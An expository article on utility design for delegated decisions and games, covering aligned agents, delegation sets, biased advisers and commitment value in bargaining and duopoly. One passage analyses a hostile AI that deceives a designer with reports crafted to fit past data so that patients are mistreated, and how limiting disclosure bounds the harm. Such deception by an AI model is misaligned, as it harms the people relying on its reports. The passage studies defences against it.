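# Should an Agent Share Its Principal's Preferences? Utility Design for Delegated Decisions and Games

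## What is being chosen when a principal designs an agent's utility?

People often delegate decisions. A homeowner sends a broker to negotiate with a buyer, shareholders hire a manager, and a programmer writes software to bid in auctions. In economics, the *principal* is the party whose interests the task serves, and the *agent* is the party that acts. The principal can often influence the agent's preferences as well as assign its task. Utility design is the problem of using that influence well.

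The homeowner hopes to sell for 320,000, would settle for 280,000, and would hate to end up with no sale. Her *true utility*, u, is a function that gives each of these outcomes a number. The broker acts on a function too, the *assigned utility*, v. She can ask him to weigh the outcomes as she does, so that v matches u, or she can tell him to treat any price below 300,000 as worse than no sale, even though she would accept 280,000. Matching is usually the right choice when nobody reacts to the broker, but it can be wrong when a buyer knows what the broker wants and may bargain differently because of it.

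### What a utility function represents

Comparing v with u takes care because the numbers in a utility function mean less than they seem to. The standard account starts from *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about a person who can compare any two lotteries and whose preferences meet three further conditions. Her preferences must not be circular, mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not change which she prefers, and no outcome may be so good or bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. By the theorem, some function u represents her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines "represents" to mean that, for all lotteries L₁ and L₂, she weakly prefers L₁ to L₂ if and only if the expected utility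 of L₁ is at least that of L₂.

We can build the homeowner's u by assigning 0 to "no sale" and 1 to "320,000". We then ask her what chance of getting 320,000, with no sale otherwise, would be just as good as 280,000 for certain. If she answers 80%, then u(280,000) = 0.8.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Any function v = a·u + b, with a above 0, ranks every lottery the same way as u, because the expected value of v is a times the expected value of u, plus b. With a = 100 and b = 50, the three outcomes get 50, 130 and 150, and a broker who maximises the expected value of those numbers still holds out for 320,000 only when his chance of getting it exceeds 80%. This change is called a *positive affine transformation*, and the theorem also implies the converse, that two utility functions that rank every lottery alike can differ only by such a transformation. Buchak points out in *Decision Theory*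 that a person's utility function is, strictly, a whole family of functions, and that anything that varies within the family, such as where zero falls, is not a fact about the person. An agent shares the principal's preferences, and is called an *aligned agent*, if it acts on any function in that family.

An agent can rank sure outcomes exactly as its principal does and still choose differently under risk. Suppose the broker's v is the square of the owner's u, which gives 0, 0.64 and 1. He ranks the three outcomes in the same order as she does, but given a choice between 280,000 for certain and a 70% chance of 320,000, he would gamble and she would take the 280,000.

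Alignment also comes in degrees. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proposes a way to measure it. The principal's and the agent's utility functions are first shifted and rescaled to a standard form, because functions such as u and 100u + 50 represent the same preferences despite their different values. Alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the two standardized functions, which ranges from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.

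An agent doesn't need to feel anything to have a utility function. Since the economist Paul Samuelson redefined "utility" in 1938, many theorists have used it to mean whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that this definition is appealing because it lets the theory cover a bee, a firm or a country as readily as a person. The definition also lets v describe a program.

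### Decision problems and games

The analysis depends heavily on whether anyone responds to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% chance of a fatal rockfall, and one carries a 20% chance of a fatal cobra bite. This is a *decision problem* because the outcome depends only on the traveller's choice and on chance. If a gunman on the far bank is trying to guess which bridge he will use, the safe bridge may no longer be safe, since she would expect him to take it. The traveller is then in a *game*, where the outcome also depends on others who choose with him in mind.

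People are in a game only when they take account of how their actions affect one another. Rasmusen (2005), in *The Rules of the Game*, gives the example of a city with only two newspaper publishers. The publishers are in a game with each other because each knows that the other's price affects its sales, but they are not in a game with their readers, because each reader ignores his own effect on the publishers. By the same test, a broker negotiating with a single buyer is in a game, while a broker selling into a large anonymous market faces something close to a decision problem.

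Suppose the broker and this buyer can each hold firm or give way. If both hold firm, there is no sale. If only one gives way, the other gets a good price. If both give way, they split the difference. The table gives invented payoffs, with the broker's first, assuming he is aligned with the owner.

| | Buyer holds firm | Buyer gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Broker holds firm** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Broker gives way** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

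A *best response* is an action that maximises a player's utility given what the others do. If the buyer holds firm, the broker's best response is to give way, for 1 instead of 0. If the buyer gives way, it is to hold firm, for 3 instead of 2. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. This game has two in which nobody randomises: the broker holds firm and the buyer gives way, or the reverse. (It has a third, in which each tosses a fair coin and expects 1.5.)

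Now suppose the buyer moves first and the broker sees her move. The broker could plan to hold firm whatever she does. If the buyer believes him, she gives way, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing plans alone. But the broker would not want to carry out his threat. If the buyer held firm, he would get 0 by holding firm and 1 by giving way, so he would give way. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such plans by requiring best responses at every point from which the rest of the game can stand alone as a game, including points that play never reaches. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, according to Saylor Academy's *Tackling Multi-person Games*. The method for finding such an equilibrium is *backward induction*, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes as solving the last moves first, taking those answers as given,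 and working back towards the start. Here the only outcome it leaves is that the buyer holds firm, the broker gives way, and the owner gets 1.

### The two-stage model

Utility design adds a stage before the decision or game. In the first stage, the principal chooses the agent's utility function v from the set available to her. In the second, the agent plays with v as his utility function, and any other players act on their own utilities. If s(v) is the outcome of the second stage, the principal's utility is u(s(v)), and she chooses v to maximize it.

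The agent's utility v matters only through the behaviour it produces, and the principal still evaluates the outcome by her own preferences. If a negotiation ends without a sale, the owner gets her worst outcome even if her broker thoroughly enjoyed negotiating. In a decision problem, v can change the outcome only through the agent's own action. In a game, v can also change it through other players, who may act differently if they know v.

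The model is also solved backward. The analyst works out what would happen under each v, then compares the results using u. If the other players see v before they act, each possible v starts its own subgame, so subgame perfection is the natural standard. However, the broker's game in the table has several equilibria when both sides move at once, so s(v) is not a single outcome until the analyst assumes which equilibrium the players reach.

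With several principals, each with an agent, the model becomes a *delegation game*. Sourbut and colleagues define its second stage as a pair of games over the same moves. One gives the agents' utilities for each combination of moves, and the other gives the principals'. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road if it has the road to itself. If both choose the same road, each gets 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, though they would have averaged 4 by splitting up. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of cooperation. It is a failure of control if a car takes the motorway when its passenger would have preferred the beach road. Their analysis takes the agents' utilities as given and does not focus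 on how principals react to one another's choice of agent, which the first stage adds.

### Ways of fixing v

In practice, a principal can get an agent with a particular v by hiring, paying, instructing or programming one, and the method limits which utility functions she can choose.

Hiring means taking a v that already exists. If the owner wants a stubborn broker, she has to find one among the brokers available.

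A pay contract determines v through the agent's own preference for money. Suppose the broker earns a 5% commission, cares only about his expected income, and finds every deal equally tiring. He earns nothing if the house doesn't sell, 14,000 if it sells for 280,000, and 16,000 if it sells for 320,000. He will hold out for the higher price only if his chance of getting it exceeds 14/16, or 87.5%, while the owner's threshold was 80%. So he is too willing to accept the lower price, even though a commission that rises with the price seems to align his interests with hers. Cutting his fee at the lower price to 12,800 would align them.

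An agent given instructions keeps his own preferences but is told to act as if he had others, so instructions work only to the extent that he obeys. The principal can also specify an action ("open at 330,000") instead of a goal. This makes obedience easier to check but gives the agent no guidance if the buyer does something unforeseen.

When the agent is a program, the designer can in principle specify v directly, without being limited by the pool of applicants or an agent's taste for money. It is less clear whether every machine has a v. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents that recommend purchases, does not assume that the agent has intentions or a utility function. It treats the system as a mapping from contexts to recommended prices and examines whether those prices rise with the user's wealth even when the user hasn't asked for that.

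That worry belongs to the ordinary *principal–agent problem*, in which the agent's utility v is fixed and the principal would prefer a different one. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) describes delegation theory as the study of handing over authority when the parties have unequal information and conflicting objectives. The broker would rather not work weekends, the owner cannot see how hard he tries, and she looks for terms that limit the damage. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) likewise starts with an AI agent whose values differ from the principal's, and examines when its greater accuracy or reach makes delegation worthwhile anyway. In this tradition, the gap between u and v harms the principal, and she would close it if she could do so without giving anything up. In utility design, the question is whether she should close it. Economists call it *strategic delegation*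 when she deliberately leaves the gap open or widens it to change what other players do. A pay contract can serve either purpose, so the contract alone does not show which problem it was meant to solve.

### What the designer of a machine has to specify

Economic theory mostly takes preferences as given and does not ask what an agent ought to want. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) argues that people who build AI systems cannot do this, because they must decide what a system pursues, how it forms beliefs, and where one agent ends and another begins. The rules settle these questions in games like chess and poker, but not on a public road. The paper is a research agenda and offers no theorem about which choices are best, but it shows how much the usual models assume.

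Conitzer warns that natural-looking objectives can mislead. A classifier built to maximise the share of cases it gets right may discriminate against a subgroup. Small errors in v can also lead to bad outcomes. Conitzer's later slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, consider two agents who each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The lower choice sets the overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 22 for choosing the lower quality, 11 for a tie, or nothing for choosing the higher. If both choose 100, each gets 111. But an agent who drops to 90 gets 112, the other then does better by dropping to 80, and so on down. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both to choose 0, so a principal who cares only about quality gets nothing, even though the agents care mostly about quality too.

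The boundary between one agent and another is also a design choice, though a less obvious one because people come in separate bodies. Cars that share software and data might count as one agent or as thousands. A buyer may expect her car to put her own safety first, and Conitzer cites research by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan suggesting that people would be unlikely to buy one that did not. Cars that put their own occupants first might then save more lives overall, because more people would use the safer technology. The boundary can also differ by purpose. Cars could pool all their data while each acts for its own occupants, or they could share a goal and keep their data separate.

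Requiring an agent's beliefs to be accurate does not settle what they should be, as Conitzer's example of a forgetful car shows. The car's software takes over only in emergencies and keeps no record of them. Half of all drivers are careful and will have one emergency, and half are careless and will have two. When the software takes over, how likely is it that the driver is careful? Some philosophers answer 1/2, since half of all drivers are careful and every driver has an emergency at some point. Others answer 1/3, since only a third of emergencies involve careful drivers. Two cars with the same v but different answers to this question could steer differently in the same emergency.

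## Should the agent share the principal's utility in a decision problem?

When nobody reacts to the agent, the principal can do no better than to give him her own utility function, as long as a few conditions hold. The proof takes only a few lines, but each condition fails in some ordinary situation.

### The case for v = u

Suppose the broker must choose one option from a fixed list, such as taking today's offer or waiting for another. He may first learn something about the market, which we can call s. For each option a, let U(a | s) be the owner's expected utility from a given s, worked out with her own probabilities. Assume the following:

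- The broker always picks an option that maximises his expected utility.
- He judges the chances as she would if she also knew s.
- Finding things out and choosing cost him nothing.
- The list of options, and the chance of each outcome under each option, are the same whatever v is.

If v = u, then for every s the broker picks an option a*(s) with the highest U(a | s). With some other v, he picks an option a_v(s) from the same list, knowing the same s. It follows that

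U(a_v(s) | s) ≤ U(a*(s) | s) for every s.

Averaging over s gives the owner's expected utility before anyone learns anything, and this average is at least as high with an aligned broker, whose utility is u, as with a broker who has any other utility function v. Ties don't matter, because two options that are equally good for an aligned broker are equally good for the owner.

The assumption that the agent maximises exactly excludes agents who sample only some of their options, and the assumption that chances are fixed excludes opponents who respond to the agent's utility v. In both cases, the principal can do better by giving the agent a v that differs from the principal's own utility.

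The argument also shows that a better-informed broker with her utility can only help, because he could always ignore s and take the option she would have taken herself. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, similarly starts from the premise that a principal has no reason to restrict an agent whose preferences are identical to hers.

Sharing u is not enough if the agent's beliefs are bad. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* draws on a 2021 theorem by Dorst and colleagues, which says that a principal will want to hand every possible problem to an agent with her utility if and only if she *totally trusts* his expectations, meaning that whenever she learns he expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too. In the paper's example, she thinks two states, a and b, are equally likely. The agent gives the true state a probability of 80% if it is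 a and 90% if it is b. He must bet on one of them, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. She would expect to get 0 by betting on her own. He always bets on the true state, so she gets 1 for certain by delegating.

### Why no other v works in every problem

The proof shows that no v does better than v = u. It does not show, though it is also true, that only positive affine transformations of u always do equally well. For any other v, there is a choice between two lotteries in which the agent picks the one the principal likes less.

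If v is not a positive affine transformation of u, we can construct a choice on which the principal and the agent disagree. If they disagree about which of two sure outcomes is better, we can offer the agent those two. (If one of them is indifferent between the two, adding a small chance of a better or worse outcome to one option makes them disagree, unless that party is indifferent to everything.) If they rank all sure outcomes alike, we rescale both functions so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. The rescaled functions still differ, so they assign different numbers to some outcome y between the worst and the best. We then pick a probability p between the rescaled values u(y) and v(y), and offer the agent either y for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The gamble is worth p to both of them, so one prefers the gamble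 and the other prefers y.

The broker whose v is the square of the owner's u assigns utility 0.64 to a sale at 280,000, while she assigns it 0.8. Both scales run from 0 for no sale to 1 for a sale at 320,000. The broker and owner therefore disagree exactly when the chance of getting 320,000 is between 64% and 80%, when he would gamble on it and she would take the 280,000. At 70%, his gamble lowers her expected utility by 0.1, and just above 64% the loss is close to 0.16.

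Outside that window, the broker chooses as the owner would. If she knew the chance was 50%, giving him her own utility, its square or the 5% commission (under which he gambles only when the chance is above 87.5%) would lead to the same sale. So a v that differs from u can work just as well in a single problem. The argument for v = u is strongest when the principal doesn't know which problem the agent will face.

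One kind of difference between utility functions is harmless, and it isn't a counterexample because Frankel counts two functions as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends on the state of the world but not on the action. For example, a broker who is gloomy in every falling market, whatever he does, makes the same choices as a cheerful one. Their utility functions do differ over lotteries that determine what the market does, but the broker never has to choose between such lotteries.

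### Limiting the menu when v cannot be chosen

Often the principal cannot change the agent's utility v. The usual remedy is to limit his choices, an approach Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. The principal specifies a *delegation set* of permitted decisions, and the agent picks one. She makes no payments that depend on his choice.

In the standard example, also used in *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024), the decision is a number and the state θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The principal wants the decision to equal θ. The agent knows θ but wants the decision to equal θ + β, where β is his bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the decision and their ideal. Holmström proved that the best menu in this setting is an interval. If the bias is upward, the agent may choose any decision up to a cap.

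The cap should equal the principal's preferred single decision for the states in which it binds. If it binds from state t upwards, that decision is the average of those states, (1 + t)/2. The cap must also equal t + β, the agent's preferred decision in state t. Setting the two equal gives t = 1 − 2β and a cap of 1 − β. With β = 0.1, the agent may choose anything up to 0.9, and the principal's expected loss is about 0.0087. It would be 0.01 if she let him choose freely, and 0.083 if she ignored him and chose 0.5. At β = 0.5 the cap falls to 0.5, and she gains nothing by delegating.

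The menu limits the damage from bias, but the principal would still prefer a smaller β. This preference changes if the agent has to work to learn θ.

### When research costs the agent effort

Ball and Gao drop the assumption that the agent bears no private cost. He starts with the same information as the principal and chooses how hard to investigate. He learns θ exactly with a probability that depends on his effort, and otherwise learns nothing. She sees neither the effort nor the result. Because he bears the cost of effort and she doesn't, he maximises u minus that cost and investigates less than she would like.

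The principal can push the agent to work harder by making ignorance worse for him. An unbiased agent who has learned nothing will choose 0.5, the safe middle. If she removes the decisions around 0.5 from the menu, failing to learn anything hurts him more, so he tries harder to learn. But she also prefers 0.5 when he has learned nothing, so removing it hurts her too.

If the agent is slightly biased, his favourite action differs from the principal's. When uninformed, he now wants 0.5 + β, and she can put the gap around that point. He then ends up at the lower edge of the gap, closer to her favourite than he would be without the bias, so his remaining uninformed harms her less even though it is just as bad for him.

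The example in the table uses one of Ball and Gao's cost functions. The agent's chance of success is 1 − e^(−x/κ), where x is what he gains from knowing θ and κ measures the cost of research. The table sets κ to 0.08, and Ball and Gao put the principal's preferred bias at about 0.036 for that value. In the rows with a gap, it extends 0.15 on either side of the decision the agent prefers when uninformed.

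| Agent | Menu | Chance of success | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | No restriction | 65% | 0.0294 |
| Unbiased | Gap from 0.35 to 0.65 | 73% | 0.0306 |
| Bias of 0.036 | No restriction | 65% | 0.0307 |
| Bias of 0.036 | Gap from 0.386 to 0.686 | 73% | 0.0290 |

The bias and the gap each make the result worse on their own, but a biased agent with the gap gives a better result than an unbiased agent who can choose freely. A much narrower gap would work better for the unbiased agent, but it would hardly change his figure. The best menu for the biased agent also caps the highest decisions, which improves slightly on 0.0290.

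Ball and Gao prove the general result for squared losses and any distribution of θ that is symmetric about its mean. If the cost of effort meets a certain condition, every sufficiently small positive bias is strictly better for the principal than no bias. In the example, the condition is that κ is at most 1/12, which means that an unbiased agent with full discretion would succeed at least 63% of the time. When κ is larger, effort responds too weakly to justify the punishment.

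The advantage is small. The principal's preferred bias never exceeds about 0.045 in this example, while delegating to an informed agent is worthwhile for any bias up to 0.5. Ball and Gao suggest that a politician might do better with a policy adviser whose politics differ from her own, but on these numbers they should differ only slightly. She also has to be able to control the menu, because otherwise a constant bias distorts the agent's decisions without giving him any more reason to investigate.

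### An agent who is less sure than the principal

In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022), research also reduces the agent's utility, but the principal chooses the agent's beliefs. In their example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, L and R, one of which is right. Both politicians get a payoff of 1 if the minister picks the right policy and 0 if he doesn't. The president thinks R is right with probability 0.7.

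Suppose first that the minister can either learn the answer, which lowers his payoff by 0.4, or learn nothing. A minister who agrees with the president expects to be right 70% of the time without research. The answer is worth only 0.3 to him, so he doesn't investigate and chooses R. To a minister who thinks both answers are equally likely, it is worth 0.5, so he investigates. By appointing him, the president raises her own expected payoff from 0.7 to 1.

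In this version the most uncertain minister is always at least as good as any other. That is too simple, because real research isn't all or nothing. A minister who leans towards R will mostly want to avoid missing the cases where R is right, and he can direct his inquiries accordingly. Ilinov and colleagues capture this by letting him choose any kind of evidence, at a cost proportional to the reduction in uncertainty he expects from it (measured by Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory). Let μ be his probability that R is right, λ the price of information, and K = e^(1/λ). If he does any research at all, his chances of choosing correctly are

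- when R is right: K(K − (1 − μ)/μ) / (K² − 1)
- when L is right: K(K − μ/(1 − μ)) / (K² − 1)

The president weights the first by 0.7 and the second by 0.3. With K = 3, ministers with different beliefs compare as follows.

| Minister's belief that R is right | Correct when R is right | Correct when L is right | President expects him to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (same as hers) | 96% | 25% | 75% |
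| 0.60 | 88% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.35 | 43% | 92% | 58% |

The minister at 0.60 does more research than the one who agrees with her, and his research is still slanted in roughly the direction she wants. The minister at 0.50 does the most research, but he is too even-handed for her because she thinks R is more likely to be right. The minister at 0.35 is worse than no minister, since she could choose R herself and expect to be right 70% of the time.

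We can find the minister's best belief exactly. Let m be the president's probability and o the minister's odds, μ/(1 − μ). The two formulas together make her expected payoff a constant minus a positive multiple of m/o + (1 − m)·o. That sum is smallest when o = √(m/(1 − m)), so the minister's odds should be the square root of the president's. Her odds are 7 to 3, so his should be about 1.53 to 1, which is a belief of 0.604. This answer doesn't depend on the price of information. If information is so expensive that this minister would learn nothing, she should still prefer him to a 50–50 minister who would learn something.

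So far the two politicians have had the same utility function and different beliefs, but Ilinov and colleagues show that different preferences can have the same effect. Suppose the minister agrees with the president that R has a 70% chance of being right, but privately likes L. With K = 3, a liking worth about 0.19, where a correct decision is worth 1, leads to exactly the same choices as a belief of 0.604 that R is right. The best agent is then slightly biased against the option the principal favours, so v should differ from u even though there are no other players. The exact equivalence depends on the simple payoffs, in which every correct choice is worth 1 and every wrong one 0.

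Banning some of the agent's options, which was essential in Ball and Gao's model, doesn't help in Ilinov and colleagues' model. In Ball and Gao's model, an uninformed agent can choose a safe compromise near the middle. Ilinov and colleagues' model has no compromise option. A lazy minister is tempted to choose R, which is also the option most likely to be right, so banning it would hurt the president more than the extra research could help.

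Both results depend on the principal not counting the agent's effort as a cost. If she had to pay a higher salary for a harder job, she would want to maximise u minus the cost of effort. An agent with her utility and beliefs already does that, so the baseline applies again. It also applies if the designer can build an agent that finds effort costless. Ball and Gao accept that the principal would most prefer an unbiased agent who learns the state at no cost.

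### Trusting an agent with one kind of problem

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* leaves out the agent's costs and instead relaxes the requirement that he be suitable for every problem. Its main theorem extends the converse above to a principal who is unsure of both the agent's beliefs and his utility. Under some technical assumptions, she should be willing to delegate every problem to him only if he meets a condition that hardly any agent could: whenever learning his beliefs and utility would make her strictly prefer one act to another, he strictly prefers it too.

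It is much easier to be trustworthy about one kind of problem than about all of them. In the paper's example, someone will offer the principal a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know x. She puts the chance of rain at 50%. The agent, who shares her utility, will put it at either 60% or 40%. She believes it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%, so she considers him far too cautious. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, she expects him to bet exactly when it will rain. At any other price he does what she would have done without him. So she should delegate whatever x turns out to be, even though she will sometimes disagree with his choice. For example, if x is 0.9 and he says 60%, he will turn down a bet she would want to take.

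That agent has odd beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to an agent with an odd utility function. Suppose the owner thinks the chance of getting 320,000 is either 95% or 30%, with equal probability, and the broker on commission knows which. Neither figure falls between her threshold of 80% and his of 87.5%, so he decides as an aligned broker would. Without him, she would put the chance at 62.5% and accept 280,000, which is worth 0.8 to her. With him, her expected utility rises to 0.875, ignoring his fee. In a market where the chance was usually about 85%, the same broker would regularly settle when she wanted him to hold out.

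For cases between these extremes, the paper proposes weighing an agent's mistakes by the size of the loss. Suppose somebody must accept or reject each gamble that comes up. The loss from a mistake is the amount lost by accepting a gamble that turns out badly, or the amount missed by rejecting one that would have turned out well. The principal should delegate if the agent's expected loss, averaged over the gambles she thinks likely, is no higher than her own. As long as both would face the same gambles, this is the same as comparing the expected utility she gets when the agent decides with what she gets when she decides herself.

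An agent may also have what the paper calls greater *reach*, meaning access to problems or options that the principal doesn't have. This drops the assumption of a fixed list of options. In one example, Alice can open any of three boxes with uncertain contents, while Bob can open those and two more that never contain a loss. They have the same beliefs and utility. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, where lower is better, so Alice should delegate to Bob. The score still penalizes missed gains, so it can disagree with a comparison of expected utility when two people face different problems. Here both measures favor Bob, who averages 1.9 a box to Alice's 0.67.

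An agent's access to better options can make up for almost any misalignment. If the worst of Bob's options is better for Alice than the best of her own, she should delegate to him even if he is trying to harm her. But in all these examples, the principal's only alternative is to act alone. By the baseline result, an aligned agent with the same knowledge and options would do at least as well for her as the misaligned one.

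### When the principal cannot tell what the agent wants

The advice to set v = u assumes that the principal can tell whether she has succeeded. If she can't, she may be able to set rules under which it hardly matters. Frankel studies a school that relies on a teacher to grade a class. The teacher knows how well each student did, but the school doesn't know whether she is harsh or lenient. Suppose she would like to give every student β points more than the school would, with β unknown and possibly negative, and that her loss is the sum of the squared distances from her ideal grades. If aᵢ is student i's grade and θᵢ is the grade the school would want, then her loss over n students is

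Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ − β)² = Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2β·Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ) + nβ².

Now the school fixes the class average. The sum of the grades can no longer change, so the teacher can't affect the terms containing β. Whatever her bias, she does best by minimising Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ)², which is what the school wants. Frankel shows that when the school knows only that the bias is constant, this rule guarantees it the best possible worst-case result across teacher types.

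The rule would do badly with a teacher who likes to give everyone a B. If the school knows only that the teacher wants better students to get better grades, Frankel recommends a strict curve, in which the school sets the grade for each rank in advance and the teacher ranks the students. Both rules rely on something the school and every possible teacher agree on.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an agent that may have no such common ground with the principal. A designer wants an AI's help in deciding which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. The AI is either aligned and reports the truth, or hostile and tries to do as much harm as possible. The designer knows from past data what share of patients need treatment and would notice a report that contradicted the data.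 The designer can control only which facts about the patients the AI sees.

Past data give the designer only limited protection against a hostile AI. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer shows the AI an attribute that 40% of patients have. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer gets 0.4. But a hostile AI could report that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. This report fits the data, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the 60% who don't need it and gets −0.6.

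A rarer attribute limits the damage. Suppose it picks out just under 20% of patients. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat the other patients, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. That would be slightly more than 40% of all patients, and the designer knows that only 40% need it. The AI can therefore influence the treatment of only the smaller group, and the designer gets about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

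Let α be the weight the designer puts on the worst case, which we can think of as the probability that the AI is hostile. Revealing the common attribute is worth 0.4(1 − α) − 0.6α = 0.4 − α. Revealing the rare one is worth about 0.2 − 0.4α, and revealing nothing is worth 0. So the designer should reveal the common attribute if α is below 1/3, the rare one if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing if α is above 1/2.

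The middle option isn't always useful. Where fewer than a third of patients need treatment, revealing more increases the potential gain and harm at the same rate, so the designer's best policy jumps from full disclosure to none when α passes 1/2. Where 52% need treatment, the middle option exists but lets the AI influence the treatment of only 4% of patients.

The cut-off of 1/2 follows from the assumption that a needless treatment is exactly as bad as a needed one is good. For a risky operation the harm might be much greater, and the designer should then stop using the AI at a lower probability of hostility. The calculation is also based on the best case for an aligned AI and the maximum harm from a hostile one. The attribute may predict need only weakly, in which case even an aligned AI would deliver less, and a hostile AI might not know enough to do that much harm.

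## Why can a different utility do better when other players respond?

The case for v = u assumed that nobody reacts to the agent, but a buyer in a negotiation may. When the buyer moves first, an aligned broker gives way and the owner gets 1. Suppose the owner instead hires a broker who would rather lose a sale than give way, and the buyer knows this. The buyer would get 0 by holding firm and 1 by giving way, so she gives way. The broker holds firm, and the owner gets 3.

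An aligned broker would also hold firm once the buyer had given way. The two brokers differ only in how they would respond if the buyer held firm, which she never does against the stubborn broker. The owner's extra 2 is *commitment value*, what a player gains because others know in advance how it, or its agent, will act. In the examples below, one principal chooses v, and the other players see v and then act on their own utilities.

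### Binding yourself by hiring someone else

The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A negotiator who is free to make concessions can expect the other side to wait for them. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) set out to explain cases such as wage talks, tariff negotiations, settlements out of court, and bargaining between a real estate agent and his customer. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling's 1960 book with first pointing out the strategic importance of being able to make firm commitments.

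You can bind yourself by giving the decision to someone with different preferences. One example in Schelling's 1960 book is gangs that use sadists to collect extortion money. If a shopkeeper refuses to pay, the gang's boss may see no profit in hurting him, and a shopkeeper who knows this may refuse. A sadist is willing to hurt him even without profit, so the shopkeeper pays.

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, starts from that passage and applies it to business. A firm is considering whether to enter a monopolist's market. If it enters, the monopolist's managers must decide whether to fight or accommodate it, and entry is profitable only if they accommodate. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 alone, 5 if it accommodates an entrant and 2 if it fights one. Managers who maximise profit would accommodate, so the other firm enters and the monopolist earns 5. Managers who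 care enough about market share to fight would keep the other firm out, and the monopolist would earn 10. Vickers concludes that firms that aim to maximise profit don't necessarily earn the most profit.

The aggressive managers don't reduce the shareholders' payoff as long as nobody enters. If a firm enters anyway, the shareholders get 2 instead of the 5 they could have had. With these numbers, the aggressive managers are worth having unless the chance that a firm enters anyway is above 5/8.

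### Moving second

Agents like these gain the most when they move second, because then v determines how the agent will respond to each possible move by the opponent. In the *ultimatum game*, the simplest case, a proposer has 10 units and offers the agent a whole number of them. If the agent accepts, the principal gets the offered units and the proposer keeps the rest. If the agent rejects the offer, the principal and the proposer both get nothing.

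An aligned agent would accept 1, because 1 is better than 0, so a proposer who cares only about what he keeps will offer no more than 1. Now let v rank rejection above every offer from 0 to 8, and rank 9 and 10 above rejection. The proposer can work out that any offer below 9 will get him nothing, while an offer of 9 leaves him with 1, so he offers 9 and the agent accepts. The principal can't safely demand all 10, because the proposer would then get nothing either way and have no reason to make a deal.

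This agent would reject an offer of 8, even though his principal would hate that. His willingness to reject it leads the proposer to offer more, because a rejection hurts the proposer too. The owner's instruction to treat any price below 300,000 as worse than no sale was meant to raise the buyer's offer in the same way.

A milder distortion of preferences achieves part of the same effect. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies players who treat some different payoffs as equal but never prefer a lower payoff to a higher one. Its example is a car buyer who regards a price of $20,000 as just as bad as $22,000, and both as worse than $16,000, in the hope of an offer near $16,000. In the ultimatum game, an agent who regards every amount from 0 to 8 as the same would be as willing to reject 8 as to accept it, so the proposer has to guess which he will do.

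### Two firms choosing quantities

When both sides move at once, the agent can't respond to what the opponent has done. A different v can still help the principal, because the opponent will try to anticipate the agent's action. Vickers's best-known application is a *duopoly*, a market with two sellers, in which one owner hands control to a manager who cares about sales volume as well as profit.

Suppose the firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂, and each earns a margin of 12 − q₁ − q₂ on every unit it sells. The price falls as their total output rises. Firm 1's profit is (12 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best response has the same form. If the people running both firms maximise profit, the two equations give 4 units each, a margin of 4, and a profit of 16 each.

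Now the owner of firm 1 pays her manager according to profit plus 3 for every unit sold. The manager therefore maximises (15 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, so his best response is (15 − q₂)/2, which is 1.5 units more than before for any q₂. Firm 2 sees the contract and expects firm 1 to produce more, but its best response is still (12 − q₁)/2. The solution is now q₁ = 6 and q₂ = 3, with a margin of 3. Firm 1 makes a profit of 18 and firm 2 makes 9.

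Other bonuses give these results:

| Bonus per unit | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
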